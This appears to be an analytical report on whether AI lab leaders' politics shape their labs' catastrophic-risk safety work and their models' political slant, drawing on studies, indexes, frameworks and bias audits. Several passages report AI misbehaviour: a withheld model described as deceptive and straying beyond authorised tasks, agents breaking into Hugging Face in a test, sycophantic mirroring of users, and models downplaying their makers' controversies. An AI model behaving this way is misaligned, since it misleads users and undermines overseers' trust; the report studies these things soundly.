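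A donation within a week looks more like compliance than a change of belief. Babenko and colleagues say they can neither prove nor rule out coercion. Employees may also have found the boss's recommendation useful because it saved them from studying the candidates.

Executives seem to move more slowly. Hudson (2025), in *Selection or Socialization?*, studied 823 American firms and found that an increase of one standard deviation in a chief executive's partisanship made their team 6% more partisan and 4% more alike. To try to separate selection from socialisation, Hudson also examined 235,591 appointments and found that strongly partisan chief executives were no more likely than others to appoint people who shared their party.

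To test for socialisation, Hudson followed the same executives over time. During their first four years under a chief executive, they were no more likely than at the start to donate to the chief executive's party. In the fifth year, they were 2.3 percentage points more likely. Hudson argues that executives who only wanted to please a new boss would have changed sooner, so the later shift may reflect real changes in belief.

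The evidence against selection is weaker than it first appears. Hudson tested whether strongly partisan chief executives choose like-minded colleagues more often than moderate ones do. The test would miss selection if all chief executives favoured like-minded colleagues to the same degree. Conway and colleagues review other research, which found that employees and executives do sort into companies along party lines and that people who fit in politically tend to stay longer. The evidence for socialisation is also weak. The fifth year's result has a p-value of 0.015, but a simple correction for testing five years would require 0.01, so one result this strong among the five could fairly easily arise by chance.

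The two studies also matter for using donations to measure staff opinion, because if employees copy their chief executive's giving, a company will look more united than it is. This is less of a concern at OpenAI, where the staff who gave to AI causes opposed their president's side.

### What carries over to AI companies

Frontier labs have several of the conditions that strengthen the effect of politics at other companies. They rely on scarce researchers, like the skill-intensive companies where Gupta and colleagues found staff politics mattered more. Their leaders also have unusual freedom, because the law has left many safety decisions to the companies. Freeman News, from Tulane University's business school, reports that a chief executive's ideology has less effect on lobbying in highly regulated industries, such as energy and finance, where firms build relationships with both parties.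 If AI becomes similarly regulated, the personal politics of lab leaders should matter less.

A leader's politics probably influence some labs more than others because the labs' ownership differs. The American Association for Physician Leadership describes research on foreign deals which found that independent directors weaken the effect of a chief executive's politics. Mark Zuckerberg's special shares give him control of Meta, and Elon Musk controls xAI, so their boards can do little to restrain them. Anthropic created a trust with the power to choose directors, OpenAI began as a nonprofit, and Google DeepMind belongs to Alphabet. A leader's politics should therefore show most clearly at Meta and xAI, while at Google DeepMind the politics of Alphabet's leaders could matter too.

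The best research designs used on other firms do not work for the five AI labs. Babenko and colleagues could compare the same employees before and after a change of chief executive, but most of the people who run the labs have been in charge for as long as the labs have competed, so there is little evidence of how a lab would behave under someone else. At a young company, the founders also hired many of the senior staff, so agreement between them could come from hiring like-minded people or from years of working together. Five labs are also too few for statistics to settle much. Even the recall study, which covered 88 firms over 14 years, left open why liberal teams were slower.

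The direction of the effect may not carry over to AI labs either. Liberal management teams had fewer faulty medical products, but that doesn't imply that a liberal lab leader would worry more about losing control of AI. The recall study is still a reason to measure a lab's care before a release separately from its speed in withdrawing a model afterwards, since the teams with fewer faulty products were slower to issue recalls.

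Medical companies could also check their decisions against a record of recalls and adverse events. AI labs have no such record for a catastrophe that has never happened, and experts disagree about whether the danger is real. A lab's leaders must decide what to test for before anyone can show them that they have overlooked something. Politics may therefore affect AI safety mainly through what leaders notice, but these studies provide the least direct evidence for that route.

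## Does ideology predict how much a lab does about catastrophic risk?

Of the four dimensions of ideology, views on regulation give the clearest prediction. If they shape safety work, labs whose leaders distrust regulation should make weaker commitments on catastrophic risk, publish less research on it, and oppose laws that would require such work.

The leaders of the five labs are hard to rank on this dimension. Dario Amodei of Anthropic has given money to the campaign for AI safety laws, while OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, has given money to that campaign's main opponent. Sam Altman's position has changed. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), a report card on AI companies, notes that he asked the Senate in 2023 for federal licensing and outside audits, then told Congress in 2025 that requiring government approval would be "disastrous". Demis Hassabis has said that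 the world must take AI's risks as seriously as climate change, but Google, which owns his lab, has opposed safety bills, as has Mark Zuckerberg's Meta. Elon Musk ran Donald Trump's drive to cut federal agencies and rules in early 2025, yet he has asked for oversight of AI since 2014.

A fair test would measure ideology by leaders' views on regulation in general, because support for AI safety laws is part of what ideology is supposed to explain. Musk counts as hostile to regulation by that measure, so we would expect xAI to do little about catastrophic risk, even though his statements about AI would lead us to expect a great deal.

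### What the labs have promised

All five labs have published safety frameworks. The table lists each framework's main terms as of June 2026, each lab's number of safety papers since 2023, and its overall Index score, where 4.0 is an A.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | Meta | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latest version | April 2026 | April 2025 | April 2026 | April 2026 | August 2025 |
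| Dangers covered | Weapons, sabotage by AI, automated research; cyberattacks and manipulation in a separate legal document | Biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, AI self-improvement | Weapons, cyberattacks, manipulation, automated AI research, models that evade oversight | Biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control | Malicious use, loss of control |
| Thresholds | Mostly descriptions | Mostly descriptions, at two levels | Descriptions, with early-warning levels | Three levels; some test scores for cyberattacks and loss of control | Test scores for weapons and loss of control |
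| What a breach triggers | Protections specific to each danger | Safeguards before release; at the higher level, during development too | Tighter security and a written argument that the model is safe | More testing and safeguards | Nothing fixed |
| Who decides | Chief executive and a designated safety officer | Leaders, who can overrule their safety advisers | An unnamed "governance function" | Chief AI Officer | Nobody named |
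| Safety papers | 46 | 28 | 40 | 9 | 0 |
| Index score | 2.66 | 2.28 | 2.01 | 1.32 | 0.65 |

xAI sets a lower threshold for catastrophe than OpenAI does. xAI counts an attack that kills more than 100 people or does over $1 billion in damage, while OpenAI starts at thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. xAI also sets numerical limits where most labs rely on descriptions. But it ties no particular safeguard to those limits, so they do little to restrain it. Under its framework, the benefits of releasing a model may also outweigh a risk found in testing.

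Anthropic and OpenAI have similar escape clauses that depend on what competitors do, even though their leaders have funded opposite sides of the dispute over state laws. In February 2026 Anthropic gave up its promise to pause on its own if a model became too dangerous. It may now consider competitors' capabilities and safeguards when deciding whether to go ahead, but if that comparison plays a major role, its board and the trust that helps choose the board must approve. OpenAI may adjust its safeguards if other companies' models have already raised the risk, but it must announce the change, avoid adding to the overall risk of severe harm, and stay more protective than the others.

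The Index's reviewers found that Google DeepMind and Meta had also weakened their pledges to pause. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) cites this as a sign that the voluntary system was eroding before governments had replaced it. Competition explains these changes better than ideology does, because the leaders of these four labs differ on regulation, yet all four labs weakened their pledges.

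The age of each lab's safety programme may also matter. Anthropic and OpenAI published their first frameworks in 2023. Google DeepMind followed in May 2024, the third frontier company to do so according to *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*. Meta and xAI followed in 2025. The Index ranks the first four labs in the same order and puts xAI last. A lab that has spent three years revising its framework should have a more detailed one, regardless of its founder's views on regulators.

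### Counting safety research

The paper counts come from a collection that Zach Stein-Perlman started for his website, AI Lab Watch, and that the Future of Life Institute extended to May 2026. It includes work that could plausibly help prevent large-scale harm, such as research on supervising very capable models or interpreting their inner workings. It excludes papers on making models more capable, as well as the reports released with new models.

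| Year | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | Meta | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 7 | 2 | 13 | 0 | 0 |
| 2024 | 11 | 12 | 11 | 5 | 0 |
| 2025 | 20 | 9 | 9 | 1 | 0 |
| 2026, to May | 8 | 5 | 7 | 3 | 0 |

Anthropic's lead depends on papers from 2025, without which Google DeepMind would be ahead by 31 papers to 26. In 2024 the three leading labs were almost level. The same people ran these labs throughout this period, so their politics cannot easily explain the change in ranking.

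The gap between those three labs and the other two, Meta and xAI, is much larger and more consistent. It fits the prediction for Meta, which has lobbied against safety rules, but it fits for xAI only if Musk's general hostility to regulation matters more than his fear of AI. A count of papers also ignores their quality, the number of researchers at each lab, and unpublished work.

### How far to trust the AI Safety Index

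For the July 2026 edition, the institute collected evidence on 37 indicators for nine companies, using public documents and a questionnaire. Seven outside experts then graded the companies in six areas, although not every expert graded every area. The experts could weigh the indicators as they liked. The institute averaged the grades within each area, then averaged the six results. It keeps the individual grades confidential, so outsiders cannot check how much the experts disagreed.

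The institute acknowledges that it cannot verify companies' claims and has trouble distinguishing a company with poor safety practices from one that discloses little. xAI did not return the questionnaire, so its low score may partly reflect a lack of disclosure. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) cautions that the scores do not certify how safely a model performs in use.

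A more serious problem for testing the effect of ideology is that companies score higher on the Index for holding some of the views being tested. One indicator covers a company's support for AI safety laws, and another covers whether it endorsed a 2025 call, promoted by the institute, to prohibit developing superintelligence. The institute also has a position on regulation. Fortune (2025) reported that when the previous edition came out in December 2025, the institute's president, Max Tegmark, blamed the companies' poor results on a lack of regulation.

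Both indicators belong to the area called information sharing, so leaving out that area removes most of the circularity. Three of the others concern catastrophic risk most directly: risk assessment, safety frameworks and existential safety, which means preparation for AI that matches or exceeds human abilities. Converting the published letter grades in those three areas to numbers and averaging them gives:

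| | Overall score | Catastrophic risk only |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | 2.10 |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | 1.97 |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | 1.77 |
| Meta | 1.32 | 1.00 |
| xAI | 0.65 | 0.57 |

The order stays the same, but Anthropic's lead over OpenAI shrinks from 0.38 to 0.13. That remaining lead is about as much as the three-area average would move if one letter grade changed by one step, such as from C+ to B-. The two labs whose leaders disagree most openly about AI laws are therefore almost level on catastrophic risk, according to a measure whose publisher favours regulation.

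Rankings also changed between the December 2025 and July 2026 editions. Meta rose from sixth place to fourth and xAI fell from fourth to seventh, although Zuckerberg and Musk controlled their companies throughout. At Meta, new managers and new laws are more plausible causes. Alexandr Wang, who had written about the danger of AI-assisted bioweapons before he joined Meta, became its Chief AI Officer in 2025. Yann LeCun, its best-known sceptic about existential risk, left that November. Meta's new framework then expanded its treatment of loss of control, but it appeared three months after California began to require such documents, so the timing doesn't show how much of the change was due to Wang and how much to the law.

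### Is persuasion a catastrophic risk?

OpenAI and Google DeepMind made opposite decisions about persuasion within five months of each other. OpenAI's first framework tracked persuasion alongside cybersecurity, weapons and model autonomy. OpenAI removed persuasion in April 2025 and said it would handle the risk through its rules for model behaviour, limits on using its tools for political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse. A slow change in public opinion would be unlikely to meet the framework's new test of immediate or irreversible harm.

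OpenAI also had a commercial reason to drop the persuasion category. Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025) noted that OpenAI's recent models had already reached "medium" risk for persuasion, the highest level at which the old rules allowed a release. That does not prove OpenAI dropped the category for this reason, and no public evidence connects the decision to anyone's views on speech.

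In September 2025 Google DeepMind (2025) added a threshold to its safety framework for what it calls harmful manipulation. It covers models that could be misused to change people's beliefs and behaviour systematically and substantially in high-stakes settings, according to Axios' *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* (2025). The company presented the new version of the framework as a response to expert advice and to lessons from using earlier versions. It also developed tests with human participants. In a study it described in March 2026, researchers recorded people's attitudes, randomly assigned them to different conditions, some with an AI model instructed to steer them, and then measured their attitudes and behaviour again. Google DeepMind (2026) still called the threshold "exploratory", so it is less firm than the limits on weapons.

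The two labs have since moved closer together on manipulation. Google DeepMind kept it in the April 2026 version of its *Frontier Safety Framework*. The following month, OpenAI (2026) published its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which has a section on harmful manipulation. This is OpenAI's compliance document for the European code of practice, which requires signatories to assess four risks, including manipulation. Anthropic also covers manipulation in its compliance document but not in its main safety policy. Meta, which refused to sign the code, left manipulation out of its evaluations.

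OpenAI had not restored persuasion to its own framework by then, so the company apparently still ranks it below the other dangers. But once a legal code called for an assessment, the labs' differing judgments had much less effect on what they published.

### Which laws have the labs supported?

California's SB 1047, which the legislature passed in 2024 and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed, was the most demanding of the American bills. If a model cost more than $100 million to train, its developer would have had to write a safety plan, keep the ability to shut the model down, and hire an outside auditor every year. The bill would also have barred these developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of mass casualties or of at least $500 million in damage from certain kinds of attack or accident.

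SB 53, which Newsom signed in September 2025, relies on disclosure. Large developers must publish a safety framework and follow it. They must also report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. It lets developers set their own thresholds.

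New York's RAISE Act, as amended, has much the same requirements but allows only 72 hours to report most incidents. Illinois's SB 315, which legislators passed in 2026, adds a yearly independent audit.

The safety chapter of the European Union's code of practice goes further than SB 53 in one respect. Companies that sign it agree to set measurable limits on acceptable risk and use them to decide whether to develop or release a model. The code is voluntary, but companies can use it to show that they comply with the EU's binding AI Act.

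| | SB 1047 | SB 53 | RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 | EU safety chapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Concerns, then cautious support | Supported | No position listed | Supported | Signed |
| OpenAI | Opposed | Disputed | No position listed | Supported | Signed |
| Google | Opposed | Trade group opposed | Trade groups opposed | Trade group opposed | Signed |
| Meta | Opposed | No public position | Opposed through trade groups | Trade group opposed | Refused |
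| xAI | Musk supported | No public position | No public position | No public position | Signed |

The American entries are based on the Future of Life Institute's evidence. Its evidence sheet lists no OpenAI position on SB 53, but its reviewers say OpenAI opposed the bill. The discrepancy seems to come from a letter in which OpenAI urged Newsom to align California with federal and global rules instead of adding separate requirements. A trade group's position is weaker evidence than a company's own, because the group's members may disagree.

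Amodei's support for safety laws matches Anthropic's record, and Meta's opposition is nearly as consistent. OpenAI's positions are harder to explain by its leaders' beliefs. The company opposed outside evaluations and incident reporting in 2024, but in 2026 it endorsed an Illinois bill that required audits, with Altman and Brockman still in charge.

xAI signed only the safety chapter of the European code. It objected to the other parts, particularly those on copyright, as harmful to innovation. This fits a view that Musk has expressed for years, that most regulation does harm but advanced AI is dangerous enough to be an exception. A general measure of hostility to regulation would miss that exception.

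### The founding of Anthropic

Ideology could also affect a lab through who chooses to work there. In late 2020 and early 2021, a group of senior OpenAI researchers left and founded Anthropic. They included Jared Kaplan, Tom Brown, Daniela Amodei and her brother Dario, who had been vice-president of research. They expected models to become much more capable as they grew larger, and thought developers needed to put more work into making them safe.

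In a 2024 interview with the podcaster Lex Fridman, Dario Amodei rejected the usual account that Anthropic's founders left OpenAI because they objected to its partnership with Microsoft and its move into commercial products. He said he had helped to commercialise GPT-3, the language model OpenAI sold access to in 2020. The disagreement, he said, was about how to develop powerful AI responsibly, and people who disagree with a company's vision do better to build their own company than to argue. Amodei has an obvious interest in a flattering account, but he did work on GPT-3.

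People continued to sort themselves this way. Jan Leike resigned from OpenAI in May 2024, said publicly that the company had put products ahead of safety, and joined Anthropic the same month. Each move like this makes Anthropic more cautious and may leave OpenAI with fewer people who would object to a release.

This looks like selection by concern about AI risk rather than by party. Brown has since given to Republicans, while Anthropic's staff have mostly supported Democratic candidates. Not everyone who stayed at OpenAI dismissed the danger. In 2023 Altman signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Hassabis, four of Anthropic's founders and two of xAI's also signed, but the Index's list of signatories includes nobody from Meta's leadership.

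Only part of that concern is political. The belief that a very capable model might escape human control is a forecast, and in the survey of AI researchers, respondents' politics did not predict their forecasts about when AI might have experiences of its own. The judgment that a private company should not decide alone how much risk to impose on everyone else is political. Anthropic's founders could have agreed on the forecast while disagreeing about what governments should do. Amodei criticised early versions of SB 1047 before giving it cautious support.

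### Doing safety work without wanting a law

Most of the technology founders in the 2017 survey wanted light regulation, but nothing in their answers suggests that they wanted to sell dangerous products. Someone with their views could spend heavily on testing and still think a state agency would do it badly. Hostility to regulation should therefore predict a lab's position on laws much better than it predicts the lab's own safety work.

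OpenAI's conduct in 2026 supports this distinction. In September, Reuters reported that the company had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model due for release in October. OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests. The Wall Street Journal reported that it was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to its authorised tasks. No American law required OpenAI to hold the model back, and the company's president had helped fund the campaign against state AI laws.

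A few weeks earlier, OpenAI had applied its own framework to a previous Astra model and rated it "Critical" for cybersecurity, the first time it had used that level. It said the rating required stronger safeguards (OpenAI, *Path to Astra*). *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the company's new monitoring adds about 20% in computing overhead. Computing power is expensive, so this is unusually good evidence of the company's priorities. In September, OpenAI also began publishing reports of its models' unexpected or worrying behaviour, starting with six cases, under a voluntary scheme set out in *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*.

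These decisions do not show that OpenAI's leaders had always intended to be so careful. In July, OpenAI agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a security test. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* attributes the tighter safeguards to that incident and Astra's hacking ability. Other evidence from the same summer suggests less caution. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded the team that assessed catastrophic risks, although OpenAI says the team still exists (Constantin 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*).

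Musk, by contrast, fears AI and wants the state to control it, but his lab does little about the danger. He supported SB 1047, the strictest of the American bills, while xAI has published no safety research that the Index counts and has the lowest score of the five labs. One possible reason is that he believes an AI built to seek the truth will be safe, which would make much of the other labs' work seem unnecessary. Another is that xAI started late and has been trying to catch up.

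Including xAI reverses the expected pattern. On the catastrophic-risk average, the two labs whose leaders supported SB 1047 score 1.3, while the three that opposed it score 1.6. Without xAI, the only supporter left is Anthropic, which scores 2.1, and the expected pattern appears to hold. Because leaving out one lab changes the direction of the relationship, these scores cannot support a general claim about ideology.

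A legal requirement to do safety work matters even for a lab that does it willingly, because the lab can change its mind. Anthropic's leaders have warned about catastrophe more consistently than those of any other lab, but they still withdrew their promise to pause even if other labs did not. SB 53 would not have stopped them, because it requires a developer to follow its published framework but allows the developer to rewrite it.

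## Does ideology predict what a company's models may say and show?

Americans have long argued about speech along party lines, so a leader's politics should be easier to detect in what a lab lets its models say than in how it tests them for dangerous abilities. If a lab's leaders want few limits on speech, its models should refuse fewer requests from either political side. If they favour one side, the models' answers should lean that way. A company can do either without the other, so refusals and slant need separate tests.

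### What the developers say they want

Elon Musk has the longest public record on speech. He called himself a "free speech absolutist" in 2022, the year he bought Twitter (now X). In April 2023 he told Fox News that he worried that OpenAI was training ChatGPT to be "politically correct", and that he would build a rival called TruthGPT, as Fortune (2023) reported. The rival became Grok, which xAI describes as "maximally truth-seeking" and politically neutral.

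OpenAI sets out its position in its Model Spec, a public description of how its models should behave. A February 2025 revision committed the company to "intellectual freedom", meaning that users should be able to explore any subject, however controversial, unless the answer could do serious harm. The December 2025 version includes the headings "Don't have an agenda" and "No topic is off limits" (Timoneda 2026, *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants*). It treats refusing to engage with controversial topics as a way of steering users, alongside manipulation and leaving out relevant facts.

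Anthropic's equivalent document is a constitution for its model, Claude. The company wants Claude to be even-handed and wants people across the political spectrum to see it as fair. It tests even-handedness by giving a model pairs of prompts that ask for opposite things, such as arguments for and against a policy, and checking whether the model helps equally with both. In the results Anthropic published in November 2025, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 94%, slightly below the 96% scored by Grok 4, which is made by xAI, a lab with very different leadership. Meta's Llama 4 scored 66%.

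On 7 January 2025, Mark Zuckerberg announced that Meta would end its American fact-checking programme, rely on notes written by users, and lift restrictions on subjects such as immigration and gender. The company would focus its automated filters on illegal content and the most serious violations. He said fact-checkers had been too politically biased, and he accepted that Meta would catch less harmful material.

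Those rules covered Facebook and Instagram, but Meta took a similar position on its AI models when it released Llama 4 three months later. It said leading models had historically leaned left. It also said Llama 4 declined fewer than 2% of questions on debated topics, down from 7% for Llama 3.3, and gave strongly slanted answers about as often as Grok did.

The new policy was consistent with Zuckerberg's 2019 speech defending free expression, but his beliefs alone do not explain its timing. Meta had started the fact-checking programme under his leadership in 2016, and he ended it two weeks before Donald Trump returned to office.

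All four companies say they want to avoid political bias, and Trump's July 2025 order against "woke AI" gave them another reason to say so. They differ mainly in what they count as a failure. Musk objects most to falsehoods told to avoid giving offence, OpenAI to refusals and hidden agendas, and Anthropic to helping one political side more than the other.

### Would a truth-seeking AI be safe?

Musk considers political correctness a safety problem as well as an unfair practice. In 2023 he said that an AI trying to understand the universe "might be the best path to safety", according to Silicon Republic's *Elon Musk is working on a ‘truth-seeking’ rival to ChatGPT*. He gave a fuller version of the argument in a February 2026 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel.

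He reasoned that nobody can understand the universe while deluded, so an AI with that goal must care about truth. He said it must also be curious, and would therefore want to see how humanity develops, because people are more interesting than rocks. He warned that if developers make an AI say things it does not believe, its assumptions will contradict one another, and it could "go insane and do terrible things". His example was HAL 9000, the computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*. HAL had orders to take the astronauts to a monolith without letting them learn what it was, so it concluded that it had to deliver them dead.

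Patel objected that physicists in Nazi Germany and the Soviet Union made real discoveries, so rigor in physics does not guarantee good values. He also said that a test can show whether a rocket engine works, but an AI could design a working engine and still lie to people about what it had done. Musk replied that "reality is the best verifier" and that people already deceive one another constantly. He added that xAI was working on tools to trace errors and attempted deception inside a model.

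The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz criticised the comparison with rocks in *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Elon Musk*. He argued that a very capable AI would compare humanity with everything else it could make from the same resources, and people might not be the most interesting option. If the AI only wanted to know where humanity was going, the easiest answer to establish would be that it was going nowhere. He also read the HAL story differently, as a case of a machine doing what it was ordered to do instead of what people wanted.

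These objections seem decisive against the claim that truth-seeking is enough to make an AI safe. Musk called his predictions probabilities and said that people would not stay in control of something vastly more intelligent. His warning about lying is stronger, because a model that learns to hide what it has found on one subject might hide things on others. Many safety researchers also want honest models. But a model can be tactful without lying, for example by setting out both sides of the abortion debate and declining to choose.

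xAI has also broken Musk's rule. In February 2025 users discovered that Grok's instructions told it to ignore sources saying that Musk or Trump spread misinformation. The company's head of engineering, Igor Babuschkin, blamed an employee who had come from OpenAI, Fortune (2025) reported. Whoever wrote it, the instruction was of the kind Musk calls dangerous, because it made the model suppress evidence for the benefit of particular people.

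### How six models treated liberals and conservatives

A truth-seeking model should give everyone the same answer to a factual question. Timoneda's September 2026 audit tested whether models do this. It covered OpenAI's GPT-5.5, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, xAI's Grok 4.3, Google's Gemma 4, and models from the French company Mistral and the Chinese company DeepSeek.

Scripted users held 7,500 conversations with the six models. In most of them, the user first made small talk that revealed a randomly assigned political identity, such as being strongly conservative on abortion. The user then asked a question like "So should abortion be legal?" and pressed twice for a direct answer. Since the scripts were otherwise the same, a consistent difference between a model's answers shows that the user's political identity affected them.

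Timoneda measured three things. Engagement is whether a model takes a position of its own, so an answer that describes both sides and stops there counts as a refusal. Stance is the position it takes, scored on abortion from 0 (illegal in all cases) to 10 (legal in all cases). Mirroring is how far the stance moves towards the user's side. With users coded from −2 (strongly conservative) to +2 (strongly liberal), it is the slope *b* in

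stance = a + b × user's identity

For GPT-5.5, *b* was 0.79, so its answers to users at the two ends differed by about 3.2 points (4 × 0.79). The table shows the average stance on abortion for each group of users.

| | Refused to take a position | Lowest group average | Highest group average |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 7% | 4.82 | 8.40 |
| DeepSeek | 76% | 0.09 | 8.21 |
| Mistral | 78% | 6.65 | 8.35 |
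| Grok 4.3 | 85% | 0.07 | 4.05 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 92% | – | – |
| Gemma 4 | 100% | no answers | no answers |

When Grok took a position, it agreed with conservatives and gave liberals an answer near the middle or slightly against them. GPT did roughly the reverse, agreeing with strong liberals and offering strong conservatives a compromise. Claude took a position in 35% of its answers to strong conservatives and 3% of its answers to everyone else. Some of those conservatives got a liberal answer, so Claude was not simply agreeing with them.

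Timoneda predicted that Grok would favour conservatives, because xAI's leaders had presented it as an alternative to "woke" assistants, and that OpenAI's and Anthropic's models would treat both sides alike, because those companies claim neutrality. The prediction was right about Grok and wrong about the other two, with GPT further from equal treatment than Claude. But xAI also claims neutrality, so all three companies fell short of their official promises. The reasoning about Grok holds only if Musk's complaints are a better guide to xAI's aims than the company's official description of Grok.

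The results do not support the prediction about free speech. GPT took a position on abortion in 93% of its answers and Grok in only 15%, although Musk is known for opposing limits on speech. This is not a perfect test, because a model that lays out the arguments without choosing has not censored anything. Musk might even prefer that, though he did not build Grok to avoid taking positions.

Four of the six models gave almost the same answer on climate change to everyone, close to the score of 10 that represented the scientific consensus. Gemma refused to take a position in about half of its answers to sceptics. Grok averaged 9.64 when it knew nothing about the user, but 6.78 with strong sceptics. Most of its answers to sceptics accepted that people cause climate change but played down how serious it is, and about a quarter took the sceptic's side outright. These answers are hard to reconcile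 with truth-seeking. All six models condemned Nazism, even to a sympathetic user.

Grok had also changed. In February 2026, Timoneda had run the same abortion script on an older version, Grok 3, which agreed with whichever side it was talking to. It averaged 9.2 with strong liberals and 1.9 with moderate conservatives. By July, Grok 4.3 still agreed with conservatives, but it averaged between 3.9 and 4.7 with strong liberals, depending on how hard they pressed.

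A single bias score would have missed most of this change, because such scores often count a refusal as a 5. If a model refuses 85% of the time and otherwise averages 2, its score is 0.85 × 5 + 0.15 × 2 = 4.55, which looks centrist. The two versions of Grok scored 5.10 and 4.72 by that method. Timoneda cannot tell whether xAI intended the change or it was a side effect of other training decisions.

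Several findings depend on few answers. Grok took a scoreable position on abortion only 122 times and Claude only 65 times. Claude's pattern may also be specific to abortion, since on Catalan independence it refused 96% of the time and treated all users alike. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 scored the answers and were also among the models tested, but the main results held when Timoneda used either model's scores alone.

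### Do models lean the way their makers do?

Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues (2024) conclude in *Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of their Creators* that models generally do. They asked 19 models to describe 3,991 political figures in up to six languages, then asked each model how favourable its own description was. They avoided direct political questions because small changes in wording can change the answers.

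Among American models answering in English, Google's Gemini described figures associated with equality and sustainability more favorably, while Grok favored those associated with national sovereignty and economic self-reliance. These results fit the popular image of both companies, but Anthropic's and OpenAI's models resembled Grok, and Meta's resembled Gemini. Anthropic's staff donate overwhelmingly to Democrats, so a prediction based on their politics would have put Claude in Gemini's group. Buyl and colleagues say they did not try to identify what caused the differences, so their title is stronger than their evidence. They also tested an early version of Grok that predated the changes Musk demanded in 2025.

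*The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) compared 43 models with American politicians, judges and voters by giving the models the same bills, court cases and survey questions. On the survey questions, Grok models were the most conservative on average, as Musk's politics would suggest. But every model, including Grok, fell on the Democratic side of the voters' scale, and two of the most conservative individual models were Anthropic's.

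The averages also hid a lot of inconsistency. Mistral Large was liberal on healthcare, immigration and abortion but strongly conservative on policing. GPT-4o was among the most liberal models on the voter survey, whereas GPT-5.4 was among the most conservative when models voted on bills as if they were members of Congress. A single political outlook among OpenAI's leaders could hardly explain both results.

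The differences look much larger when models are forced to choose. In October 2026 Convovo, a research studio led by the Cornell professor Tapan Parikh, asked two models whom to vote for in nearly 500 midterm races and told them to name one candidate. Grok 4.7 chose the Republican in 92% of its answers and GPT-6.1 Sol chose the Democrat in 97%, according to Bot Mutiny's *Grok, GPT Midterm Picks Split by Party, Study Finds* (2026). Grok chose the Republican in 47 of 72 heavily Democratic districts. OpenAI objected that the test used its developer interface and did not reflect what people see in ChatGPT.

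The models had searched the web before answering, and Grok's results included a Christian conservative voter guide in 39% of cases and posts on X in 41%. Begeek's *Une étude pointe les biais électoraux du chatbot d’Elon Musk* (2026) reports that Grok declined to choose in 27 of 30 cases when the researchers removed its web access. Much of its slant seems to have come from what it searched for and found. The researchers also found extra hidden instructions in some of the requests to Grok, so they could not rule out deliberate steering.

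Grokipedia, the encyclopedia that xAI's model writes, has a different kind of slant. Posztos (2026), in *Grokipedia stretches the US political spectrum*, compared its biographies of 1,614 American politicians with Wikipedia's and estimated how conservative each biography's author seemed. Grokipedia's author seemed more conservative than Wikipedia's for nine in ten Republicans but only about half of Democrats. The best predictor was the politician's own ideology, which affected the tone about twice as strongly on Grokipedia as on Wikipedia. Grokipedia's biographies of the most liberal politicians were further left than Wikipedia's.

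If loyalty to Musk's party had shaped the text, liberal Democrats would probably have gotten biographies written from a conservative point of view. Posztos also found no extra slant for Republicans in races where Musk's political committee had spent money. This may be because the model stays closer to each subject's view of themselves, much as Grok 3 did with its users.

### Why slant is weak evidence of intent

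A model can acquire a political slant at several stages of development, though outsiders usually see only the finished product. The model first learns to predict the next word in a collection of text, which contains more of some opinions than others. Developers then show it examples of good answers. Next, human raters rank several answers to the same question, and further training makes the model more likely to give the kind they prefer. Raters tend to like answers that agree with them, which is one reason models tell users what they want to hear. Finally, the developer may add filters and a system prompt, a set of instructions the model receives before every conversation.

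Aldahoul and colleagues tried to separate two of these stages. They gave the same survey questions to three models before and after the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant: Falcon 3 from Abu Dhabi, Llama 3.1 from Meta and Qwen 2.5 from the Chinese company Alibaba. Before this training, nearly all their scores were close to the political centre. Afterwards, all three had moved left by 1.0 to 3.4 points on a scale from roughly −5 to +5, and their scores were close to those of Americans who call themselves strong Democrats.

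Alibaba, Meta and a state-backed institute in Abu Dhabi are very unlikely to have all wanted their models to sound like strong Democrats. More probably, ordinary methods of making a model polite and helpful also push it to the left on American political questions. Three families of models are a small sample, but they show that a left-leaning model need not have left-leaning makers. Buyl and colleagues also found that the same model, with the same makers, judged political figures differently depending on the language of the question.

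Grok 4's answers became slanted toward Musk's views without anybody having to put those views there. In July 2025, users noticed that it sometimes looked up Musk's opinions before answering controversial questions. The Decoder reported that no line in its system prompt told it to do so. The programmer Simon Willison (2025) quoted xAI's explanation, which was that the model reasoned that an AI has no opinions of its own, but knew that xAI had made it, so it searched for what the company or Musk had said.

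Models can also favour the companies that made them. In *Corporate Loyalty*, Finke and Casper (2026) asked 21 models from seven companies to discuss 206 negative news stories about those companies. xAI's models scored 0.15 on a scale where 1 would mean that a model was entirely favourable to its own maker and entirely unfavourable to the others. Models from DeepSeek, Anthropic and OpenAI also played down their makers' controversies, but the study found no such evidence for models from Meta, Google or Alibaba.

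This pattern does not follow political lines. Anthropic's and xAI's models both have this fault, though the companies' people have very different politics. Anthropic's constitution says that Claude should not privilege Anthropic's interests, and Finke and Casper could not determine whether any of the companies intended the pattern.

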